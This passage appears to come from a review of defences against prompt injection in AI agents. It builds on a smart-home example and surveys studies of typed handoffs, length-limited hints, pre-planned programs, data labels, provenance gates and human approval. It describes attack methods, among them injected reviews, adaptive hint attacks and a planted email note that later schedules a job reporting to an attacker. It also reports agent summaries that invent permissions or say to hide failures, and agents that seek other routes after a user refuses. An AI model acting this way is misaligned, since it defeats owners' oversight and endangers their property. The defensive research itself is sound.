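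Labelling the notes as private and blocking any reply based on them stops this leak, but it blocks honest replies too. Even then, a plan can reveal a fact about the notes if it uses the answer to choose between two harmless fixed replies. The house can avoid most of these problems by giving the filter nothing private to read alongside the delivery notes.

An opaque reference doesn't help when the right action depends on what the message contains. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob et al., 2026) tested this on 232 real software bugs, each described in a report that a stranger could have written. An undefended agent fixed 61% of them. When one agent read the report and another edited the code, but the first could not send anything to the second, they fixed none.

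Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a system by Kim and colleagues, works around this limit by replacing untrusted data with a label such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can put the label in a tool call, and ordinary code swaps the real data back in. The agent can also send a question about the data to an untrusted agent with few privileges, whose answer comes back as another label.

Sometimes the trusted agent has to follow untrusted text, as when a user asks it to install a program from an online guide. PFI then shows the user the text and its source and asks whether to trust it. It also asks before untrusted data goes into an operation that the untrusted agent couldn't perform on its own. By default, such operations include showing the data to the user in a final answer.

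Kim and colleagues tested PFI on four models from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. PFI raised the share of tasks that the agent completed without falling for an attack from 28% to 56% on AgentDojo, and from 3% to 68% on a set of operating-system tasks. No attack succeeded, but the researchers counted an attack as failed whenever PFI warned the user, which assumes that users heed the warnings.

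PFI raised about 1.5 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for a system that asked before every tool call. At PFI's rate, the owner would get about 30 questions a day from 20 events with free text. PFI also nearly doubled token use on AgentDojo and increased it 3.5 times on the operating-system tasks. The 2024 models often mishandled the labels, which accounted for more than half of the tasks that failed only with PFI. Newer models would probably do better.

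### Typed fields

Willison allowed one exception to the rule against passing on the quarantined model's output. If the model only chooses from a fixed set of categories, ordinary code can check the choice and pass it on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) turned this exception into a general method. The quarantined agent may send four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. A handoff can combine several of these values and also include opaque references.

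The developer enforces the types with structured outputs, a feature of most model services that restricts replies to a given format. Only asking a model to follow a format would be risky. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 attempts to corrupt industrial documents that language models generate. Attacks designed to break the document's format succeeded 61% to 71% of the time, depending on the task.

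Jacob and colleagues built three agents with typed handoffs and compared each with an undefended version.

| Task | Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: typed | Attacks succeeded: undefended | Attacks succeeded: typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

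In the shopping test, the agent had to find and buy a particular product on a simulated website. The attacker wrote a product review containing an instruction to leave the page. With the typed handoff, the quarantined agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for relevance. The shopping agent received only the median scores and the number of reviews, and it did as well as the undefended agent.

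The scheduling agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker, the person at the other end, tried to get the contents of the user's calendar. The quarantined agent passed on a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of slots. Any description of the meeting was passed as an opaque reference, and the system copied the description into the calendar once the two sides had agreed on a time.

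That copying step is risky because the privileged agent can read the calendar, and if it later opens the entry, the stranger's text enters its context. The attacks on Gemini began with this kind of calendar text. The system therefore has to keep treating the text as untrusted after storing it. Dongol reaches a similar conclusion about a 2024 attack that planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In Dongol's model, protection holds in later conversations if the system treats loading the memory as reading untrusted text.

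Typed fields suited bug fixing least, because most of the useful information in a bug report is prose. The quarantined agent chose one of about 50 bug categories, estimated the size of the fix, and listed suspicious places in the code by file number and line number. A planner that never saw the report used this list to write three plans. A quarantined judge, which saw the report, returned the number of the best plan. The defended agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended one.

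Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields for the bugs. Having to choose the fields in advance is the method's main drawback, because a typed handoff rules out any task that depends on a detail the developer didn't foresee. If the driver writes that the parcel is with the neighbour at number 12, the house agent can't learn this unless the owner has created a field for it.

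A typed handoff has no place for an instruction of any kind, which makes the zeros in the table less surprising. Each test used only one kind of instruction, but a stronger command would have failed too.

### Counting the possible messages

The number of messages a format allows is a rough measure of how strict the format is. If there are N possible messages, one message carries at most log₂ N bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this limit to bound how much a manipulated model can leak through a typed interface.

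Suppose the house's handoff has three fields: one of eight kinds of event, an urgency from 0 to 10, and a yes or no for whether someone needs to be at home. This allows:

8 × 11 × 2 = 176 messages

log₂ 176 ≈ 7.5 bits

A text of 200 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters of plain English text, can carry up to:

200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,300 bits

Ordinary English uses only a small part of that capacity, but 200 characters is still enough for two or three sentences.

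The owner can test all 176 messages. Running the house agent ten times on each would take 1,760 runs and would show whether any of them leads it to open the door. The result may also depend on the time of day and the owner's instructions, so one round of tests wouldn't cover every case. By contrast, the number of possible 200-character texts has 396 digits, so nobody can test more than a tiny sample.

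With so few messages, the owner could even replace the house agent's decision with a 176-row table. The privileged side would then resemble the monitor in OpenSSH.

Each extra field multiplies the number of possible messages. Adding the hour of delivery multiplies the 176 messages by 24, to 4,224, or about 12 bits. The scheduling agent had 63 one-hour slots to choose from, so a list that could contain any combination of them would carry at least 63 bits. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small limit on the length of lists, so that an attacker can't use one to encode text. Whole-number fields also need a limited range, since a number of unlimited length can encode text of any length.

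The calculation also covers only one message. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, applies the same reasoning to a private agent that sends mail to an agent with internet access. A k-byte message can leak at most 8k bits of private information, provided its length is fixed. The timing and number of messages can carry information too. In the house, someone who can trigger 20 webhooks can influence 20 handoffs, which together carry about 150 bits. If the house agent starts each event with a fresh context, it at least doesn't read all 20 together.

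### A typed field can carry a lie

The number of bits in a message is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A yes/no field for whether the owner has agreed to let a courier in carries only one bit, but a false "yes" can lead the privileged agent to unlock the door.

Jacob and colleagues place this problem outside their threat model. They define prompt injection as input that makes a model depart from its task, and an agent that acts on false information is still doing its task. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the quarantined agent produce a misleading handoff. This boundary is reasonable for a paper about prompt injection, but the owner of the house wants to keep strangers from opening the door by any kind of attack.

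Attackers are likely to supply false values. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks that falsified a document's contents were the most successful kind in all six tasks, with success rates ranging from 74% for procurement to 97% for predictive maintenance, where a model judges when a machine will need repair. Type checks don't catch false values, because a false hazard class fits its field as well as the true one.

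How much a lie matters depends on how the privileged agent uses the field. In the shopping test, each review affects only its own pair of scores, and one extreme score barely moves a median. An attacker would need to write about half the reviews to control the result. A false bug report can send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file, but the agent then reads the code there and may find nothing wrong. A parcel has only one delivery note, so the house agent has nothing to average and often no way to check the claim.

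Kim and colleagues treat false data as part of the threat. PFI can't verify a claim, but it tracks the claim's source and asks the user before acting on it. They compared PFI with an earlier design that used references but didn't ask the user. The earlier design stopped prompt injections but not attacks that relied on false data.

For the house, the safest approach is for the filter to pass on nothing about permission. It can report that a delivery is due, while ordinary code checks the owner's records for consent to enter. The gateway can also copy the delivery status and time window directly from the courier's signed webhook, so these facts don't depend on the filter.

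The delivery note itself can go to the owner's phone as an opaque reference, as the meeting description did in the scheduling test. The owner would then learn that the box is heavy. A lie in the note couldn't open the door by itself, but it could still mislead the owner. Willison warns that text shown to a person can trick them into visiting a harmful site or copying private information somewhere unsafe.

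### A hint with a length limit

Typed fields work poorly when a decision depends on prose. Hu and colleagues therefore allow free text in Twin Agent but limit its length.

Twin Agent uses two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text, and only the Safe Agent, which never reads that text, can take privileged actions. At each step, the Explore Agent receives the Safe Agent's history and may send back one hint about what to do next. The hint only needs to contain what the Safe Agent is missing. Hu and colleagues borrowed this idea from video compression, which can save space by storing only the difference between a frame and its prediction.

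They express the goal as an optimisation problem:

minimise D( π_s(T, H, I), π(T, U, I) ), with the length of H at most b

T is the trusted material, such as the user's request, and U is the untrusted material. I is the Safe Agent's history, and H is the hint. π(T, U, I) is the action an unrestricted agent would take with the untrusted material in its context, and π_s(T, H, I) is the Safe Agent's action when it has the hint instead. D measures how different the two actions are, and b is the length limit. So the best hint is the one that brings the Safe Agent's action closest to the unrestricted agent's.

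The system never calculates D. It simply prompts the Explore Agent for a compact hint and cuts off or blocks anything over the limit.

Under this formula, if the untrusted text contains a successful injection, the ideal hint would reproduce the action the attacker wants, because the unrestricted agent would take that action. The formula describes usefulness, not security, so security has to come from the limit and from the Safe Agent's own resistance to injection. To strengthen that resistance, Hu and colleagues tell the Safe Agent to treat hints as information, not commands. They also have a language model check each hint for injections.

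Using GPT-5.2 and hints limited to 100 characters, Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 97% to zero. Jacob and colleagues tested typed fields on a somewhat different set of bugs, so the results aren't directly comparable, but hints seem to preserve much more of the agent's ability.

The results on other tasks were less even. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 200 characters, the attack success rate fell from 41.5% to 0.1% and overall task success stayed at about 62%. However, task success fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks that used the chat service Slack, but rose on travel and banking tasks. On 60 customer management and finance tasks, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 10% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so attacks still succeeded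 on two tasks with each model.

Hu and colleagues also varied the hint limit from 50 to 200 characters and tried removing it. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs, but attacks on the Safe Agent also succeeded more often. They measured bug fixing on only 20 bugs, so each bug changes the success rate by five percentage points. The results support the general trend but aren't precise enough to identify a safe length. With a limit of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

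The limit applies to each hint, not to the whole task, so hints of 100 characters could pass on a total of 3,000 characters over 30 steps. This matters for the stronger, adaptive attack that Hu and colleagues tried.

In the attack, a language model first searched for short hints that might make the Safe Agent take a harmful action. The attacker then put an injection in the bug report to make the Explore Agent copy one of those hints. The Explore Agent did so every time, so the attacker controlled it completely.

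When Hu and colleagues tested a single step, the Safe Agent resisted every malicious hint. Over whole tasks, it took the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). At least one malicious hint got past the check in 57 of the 232 cases, so the Safe Agent took the harmful action in about one in five of the cases where a hint reached it.

Hu and colleagues reran the 11 cases five times each, and the attack never succeeded again. They conclude that the earlier successes were random. That may be true, but an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need to predict which attempt will work. The search optimised each hint for a single step because searching over whole tasks would have cost too much. A better-funded attacker might therefore do better. Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee.

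### Do successful injections have to be long?

Twin Agent relies on the assumption that short injections rarely work on the strongest models. Hu and colleagues base this assumption on their own observation that attacks on recent models tend to need long texts.

*AutoPI* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that limiting a hint's length makes it safe. It tests an automated search for injections on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. The successful injections from its main search had a median length of 31 words, or roughly 180 characters, so about half of them might fit in a 200-character hint, though far fewer would fit in 100.

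Attacks from three other methods in the same comparison had median lengths of 70, 112 and 219 words. These differences are large, so the length of a successful attack partly reflects how the attacker searched, and long attacks on a model don't prove that shorter ones would fail. However, Qwen3.6-35B is not among the strongest models, and these injections didn't have to get past an Explore Agent and a separate check.

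Stronger models seem to resist ordinary attacks better. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages. Small models followed them 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for closed-source models. But nobody had adapted the injections to the models tested, and some models avoided them only because they failed to process the page. The result supports the assumption about strong models but not the one about short texts.

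Even a very short text can suggest an action. The 2025 paper on design patterns proposed that a coding agent could read outside documentation in a strict format, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison questioned whether even this was safe, because an inventive attacker might choose a method name that suggests running a dangerous command.

A lie can be even shorter. "The owner agreed" takes 16 characters, and nothing in it would obviously trigger a check for commands. The attacks on Twin Agent's bug fixing tried to make the agent delete a file or write a secret code into a new one, and both actions look out of place in a bug fix. Hu and colleagues didn't test hints that contained only a plausible lie. *On Task, Off Track* found that models resist plain orders better than subtle misdirection. The assumption therefore seems fairly sound for commands sent to the strongest models,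 but it offers little protection against false claims.

### Free summaries

A free-form summary doesn't rule out any tasks or guarantee anything, so Willison's rule forbids it. Paul and Nandy point out that filters at a system's entrance can't catch an injection that one agent passes to another, because they never inspect messages between agents.

Summaries nevertheless stopped nearly all of the attacks in the email experiment by Cheng and Tsao. Fixed fields stopped the rest, but two of the four, the body summary and the action items, held free text, so this was not a typed handoff. An attacker who can influence the action items can put an instruction where it would look natural. Cheng and Tsao warn that their defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that survive in the fields.

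A free-form summary can also include permissions that nobody gave, even without an attack. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of context. The agent drops most of its history and continues from the summary. Chu gave two small open models a set of office and coding tasks and kept a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do.

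A simple program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers checked those against this record. They found false claims of permission in 1 of 1,044 summaries from Qwen3-8B and in 14 of 1,094 from gpt-oss-20b. The true rates are probably higher, because the readers did not see the unflagged summaries. Some of the false claims cited an approval that the person had already withdrawn, and others were based on a casual remark from someone with no authority to approve anything.

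Chu then restarted the agents from the same point with the false claim replaced by neutral text. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu planned the first comparison only after seeing some of the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Larger models may also make fewer such mistakes, although Chu cites reports from OpenAI of similar problems in training its own models. In one report, 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

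In a further test, Chu planted a false approval in the summary and added the correct permissions after it. The correction only partly overrode the false claim. A house agent may therefore act on a false summary even when it also receives the owner's true instructions.

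## Which safeguards still hold when the filter has failed?

Suppose the filter passes on a delivery note falsely stating that the owner agreed to let the driver in, and the house agent acts on the claim by requesting the unlock tool. Ordinary code between that request and the lock can still keep the door shut, however convincing the note was.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, aim for a system in which an injection can cause unsafe suggestions but never forbidden actions. In their design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, and a program containing no model allows or denies it. They point out that this doesn't prevent harm done through permitted actions. The house agent is permitted to open the door, so a rule based only on the tool would either keep the door shut for everyone or let any note open it. The program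 also has to take into account what led to the request.

### Plans made before reading

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the system repairs a flaw in his own Dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, as in Dongol's analysis, an injection can't change the plan but can corrupt an answer that the plan uses. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, an injection in the notes that contain Bob's address can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead.

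In CaMeL, the privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when a step needs information from untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and a value derived from another inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policies. A policy might always allow reading email but require the user's approval to send it to any address that isn't trusted.

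The CaMeL paper does not consider prompt injection solved. People have to write and maintain the system's policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, showed how much depends on those policies. In their smart-home test, the owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL produced the right plan, but an injection in the message replaced the ID, and the attacker got access. A policy requiring a trusted ID should have caught this. But it would also have stopped the genuine request, because the daughter's real ID came from the same message. The owner would have had to confirm the ID either way.

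A fixed plan suits a request because the user states the goal before any untrusted text arrives. With an event, the untrusted text arrives first, and often nobody has asked for anything. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a definition that makes the difference precise. Let D be the possible states of the data, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data is d. The task is data independent if

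⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data turns out to be. Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data independent, but checking those emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar entry if there is one is data dependent, because the right actions depend on what the emails contain. The instruction "Deal with whatever the courier sends" is clearly data dependent too.

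Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo and found that between 5% and 10% of the office and travel tasks were data dependent, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. All of these tasks began with a user's request, so the share is probably higher among tasks that begin with an outside event.

The owner can partly get around this by writing a plan for the courier's webhooks in advance, with a branch for each kind of message. If the quarantined reader reports a delivery, the plan messages the owner, and if it reports a routine scan at a depot, the plan does nothing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent gives another. Untrusted data can still determine which branch runs, but it can't add a branch. A delivery note therefore can't open the door unless the plan already has a branch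 that opens it, in which case whoever writes the note may be able to select that branch.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) checks each plan for such dangerous branches before it runs. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the plan, verifies properties such as "confirmation comes before any high-impact action". If a plan fails, the privileged model must repair and resubmit it.

Writing branches in advance works only for situations that somebody anticipated. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, identifies this as the main limit. When a task is vague, the planner must cover exponentially more branches, which raises costs and makes the plans worse. A prepared plan could work well for a courier's messages, which come in a few predictable kinds, but would work less well for an inbox.

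### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets an agent plan after reading untrusted text but then restricts what it can do. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people allowed to read all the pieces may read the result. If only the owner may know that nobody is home, the agent can't send the courier a reply that draws on that fact.

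FIDES also labels the agent's context. As in the Dual LLM pattern, the agent gets a variable's name in place of untrusted data. The agent can open the variable if it needs the contents, but its context then becomes untrusted. Before each consequential tool call, code checks that the agent made the request in a trusted context.

In the house example, the gateway could label the courier's status and time window as trusted and the delivery note as untrusted. The house agent could then plan around the delivery and send the note to the owner's phone without reading it. If the agent did read the note, the lock would reject the agent's requests. In both cases, the false consent would not unlock the door.

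As an exception, a FIDES policy may accept a quarantined model's yes-or-no answer about untrusted text as grounds for a consequential action, because the answer carries only one bit. The owner of a lock should avoid this exception because, as with typed handoffs, an attacker could still lie about whether the owner agreed.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The 21 succeeded because the agent could open the variables that hid the text and carry on as usual, so hiding the text wasn't enough without the checks.

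The checks also stopped the agents from completing many ordinary tasks. The table gives the share completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

These rates are out of date, and even at the time a stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure for FIDES from 41% to 68%. The finding of zero successful attacks should stay valid longer, because it depends on correct labels and policies, not on the model. Some of the lost tasks will still fail, however, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

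In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparisons of this kind because an agent without such checks would in practice ask a person before each consequential action. They argue that a fair comparison should count how many of those approvals the labels make unnecessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24% to 36% with labels and checks, and to 50% with FIDES. It reached 59% with a new agent, Prudentia, which takes the labels and policies into account when planning.

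The experiment had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which then counts as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. Endorsement would be a poor choice for the delivery note. A delivery leads to at most one important action, so endorsing the note would save the owner no questions, and it would make the false consent trusted along with the weight of the box.

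### Rules about paths between agents

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't change. It labels the tools, agents and databases rather than each piece of data, and it records which of them passed information to which.

A tool's labels include its sensitivity, whether it reads, writes or executes, and whether it acts on something physical. Agents and databases are labelled either "trusted" or "unfiltered". Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the recorded path against the rules. One rule denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.

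In the main case, a user installed a web-search agent whose developer had hidden an instruction in it to have the smart-lock agent open the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent followed its request. With SEAgent running, the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlock tool matched the rule, so the door stayed shut even though the lock agent had still been deceived.

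On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an agent with no defence and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark. IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that separates the tools but leaves planning to a language model. In the same InjecAgent test, it let through 43% to 55% of the attacks in which poisoned text from a database reached its planner. SEAgent's policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

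There were no false alarms in harmless tasks that used one or two tools, and the rate was 5.13% (two cases) in tasks that used more. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also give strangers a way around the rule, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

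The usability results varied more between tasks than the averages suggest. With the module that carries information from one request to the next, the share of correct tool calls fell from 74% to 50% in tasks with two tools, although it rose in the others. The evidence on deception between agents comes from case studies because no large benchmark existed.

SEAgent would need some adjustment to handle events. Its record of each run starts with a user's request, but a webhook doesn't come from a user. It also labels agents by who made them, but a filter's label needs to reflect what the filter reads. The owner would therefore have to label the filter "unfiltered" even if it came from a developer they trust. Nothing the filter forwarded, including genuine requests, could then lead to an unlock unless the owner changed the rule from "deny" to "ask".

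Two of SEAgent's defaults would be risky for a front door. First, SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a typo in a rule could disable a protection unnoticed. The published text of its main rule against prompt injection has one, with the label "integrity" written as "integrality". Second, when SEAgent asks the user about an action, the user can answer "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. An owner who chose that answer once for a delivery could be letting in every later courier who sends a similar message.

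### An email that takes effect days later

All of these checks are harder to apply when the action happens days after the untrusted text arrives. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, use the term "sleeper channel" for an attack that an agent stores in one place and that later takes effect through another, with no further action by the attacker. The text might persist as a memory, a skill, a file or a scheduled job.

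The paper's main example follows an email through OpenClaw's code as it stood on April 27, 2026. The email contains a plausible tip about a daily health check for the computer, along with a web address that the attacker controls. The agent's memory system summarises the email in a note that includes the address. Some days later, the owner remembers the tip and asks the agent to set up the health check. The agent finds the note and schedules a daily job that reports to the attacker's address.

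OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the owner, but this check passes because the owner did ask for the job. The agent then applies the owner's authority to an address that the attacker chose, much as the compiler in Hardy's story applied its own authority to a file name that a user supplied. Creating the job produces no new event for a filter agent to inspect.

Maloyan and Namiot tested OpenClaw's markers and security warning by giving a model the warning, the marked note and the owner's request. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. A two-stage version of the test produced the attacker's result in 7 of 10 trials. These samples are small, and Maloyan and Namiot withheld the model's name. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the owner had asked for the job and the note supplied the missing detail.

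Their proposed defence keeps a record of provenance outside the model. Each source is a combination of channel, person and device, such as an email from a particular sender. For a piece of data b, τ(b) is the set of sources it came from directly, and Π(b) is the set of all sources that contributed to it. For anything made from several pieces, the rule is:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

Each result inherits the sources of all its inputs. A note stored from an email has the email's sender as a source. A job scheduled from that note and the owner's request has both the sender and the owner as sources. Sources are never removed, and the gate stops an action if any of its sources is untrusted.

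The same rule covers the text the model writes when it requests a tool. That text inherits the sources of everything in the model's context, so rewording an email doesn't remove its sender from the record.

A gate in ordinary code checks each action that would affect anything outside the agent, last beyond the session, or change something others will read. It allows the action only if every source is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. If it can't establish where something came from, it blocks the action.

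Before the owner approves an action, the gate computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from the action's type, data, settings and target, and the owner's device. The owner approves this hash on a separate device that the model can't write to. If anyone changes the action afterward, for example by altering the web address, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply. The approval also expires, and it contains a random number that the gate accepts only once, so it can't be reused.

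Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate lets through has either only trusted sources or a valid approval, provided that seven assumptions hold:

- Every read and write passes through one of the system's ten checkpoints.
- Only the code that receives messages can set their source labels.
- The system can list everything that influenced an action, and refuses if it can't.
- Approvals arrive only through the separate channel.
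- Nobody can forge an approval.
- The system keeps a permanent record of used approvals.
- Nobody can find two actions with the same fingerprint.

Standard cryptography can satisfy the last assumption and much of the fifth. The first is much harder to satisfy in a program like OpenClaw, where an add-on could write a file without passing a checkpoint. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the whole system. A stricter version also gives each add-on a signed list of permitted actions, following Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline on which powers an agent may combine.

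Maloyan and Namiot had not yet measured how often attacks succeed against the gate or how much ordinary work it blocks. Their code implements five of the ten checkpoints, those needed for scheduled jobs, and comes with 42 tests. In one test, the gate blocks the health-check job, and in another it allows a job that came only from the owner. They planned a larger study with at least 200 runs per condition, including attacks that take effect after 50 harmless turns and 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much legitimate work the gate prevents.

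Because an action inherits the sources of everything in the session, one email from a stranger would mean that every later consequential action in that session needs approval. OpenClaw starts a new session for each webhook by default, which would help as long as the agent doesn't then load an old note with an untrusted source.

### Checks on the action itself

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, by the independent researcher Qishuai Jing, reports measurements made on the assumption that the attacker already controls everything the agent writes. The results therefore show which safeguards still hold when all the models have failed.

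In this design, a planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person to decide. If nobody answers, the gate denies the action. An executor checks the approval again before carrying out the action, and an auditor reviews the record later. The planner can submit an ordinary command or a structured request. The structured request is easier to check because it names the operation and the exact file paths.

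Jing tested eight versions on 313 cases involving files and commands on a Windows computer. The attack success rates below come from 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by disguising it.

| Protection | Attacks succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
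| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

These rates count a request for a person's approval as permission, because a compromised agent might approve its own requests. An attentive owner who refused such requests would therefore stop more actions than the table suggests.

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes entirely from the sandbox, which restricts where programs can write, whatever form the command takes. The sandbox also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), mainly because the gate allowed some folders that the sandbox didn't. Having both allow the same folders should remove some of these refusals.

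The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour for the full benchmark. Jing then ran attacks against the actual sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that properly tested it (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the five attacks that succeeded were not the five the model had predicted. One successful attack deleted a file on a different drive, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. In a separate comparison, turning the sandbox off let through 45 of 88 attacks that it had stopped, so the sandbox does help, even if the exact rate is uncertain.

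The tests also support limiting each approval to one exact action and one use. In an early version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace its contents before it ran. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Once the executor compared the file's fingerprint with the approved one, none of the seven worked. Another version sometimes let an agent reuse old approvals. It blocked only 77.8% of these attempts, but 100% after each approval was limited to one use. Jing found both faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

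Instructions to the model were a poor substitute. Jing told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and gave them 59 of the disguised actions. If requests for confirmation again count as permission, Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of the actions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. This way of counting penalizes the models for asking a person, which they had been told to do. But the models were also inconsistent. When given the same case five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 49% to 71% of cases.

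The gate uses no tokens and usually takes a few milliseconds. It can only enforce rules that somebody can write down, such as a list of protected folders. Rules for a lock are easier to write than rules for a Windows command line, because there are far fewer ways to phrase a request to open a lock.

### What human approval catches

Most of these systems hand difficult cases to a person, which helps only if that person reads the question. The person can know things that no label records, such as whether they agreed to let the driver in.

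In August 2026, Anthropic changed its programming agent, Claude Code, so that a classifier reviews most actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

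Most requests from a programming agent are harmless, and a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test is how often they stop the harmful requests. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports a comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

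The decline over a session is fairly direct evidence of habituation. Even fresh testers missed five in six, so a second problem may be that many did not understand what the commands would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found both problems among 290 incident reports about agents and files. Human review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval questions per session. In 31, the question showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the question should also show whether the user can undo the action.

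People seem to take some approval requests seriously. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but they are also rarer and easier to understand. A prompt such as "Open the front door now?" is also rare and easy to understand.

How often the owner gets that question depends on the rules. If the gate sends it for every flagged event, as in the earlier example with 20 false alarms a day, the owner will have answered 50 questions by the third day. If the gate sends it only for unlocking, the owner might get one or two a week.

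The wording of the confirmation question and the channel it uses also matter. A misdirected spoken "yes" opened a window through Gemini, so it would be unwise to let the house agent write the question or interpret the answer. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing where the data came from and whether it is trusted, using labels that an attacker can't change.

A user's refusal may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. If the house agent can also open the door through a scheduled job or a general smart-home tool, those routes need the same check as the unlock tool.

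### Rules for the house agent

These results suggest a short set of rules for the house, all enforced by code that neither agent can change.

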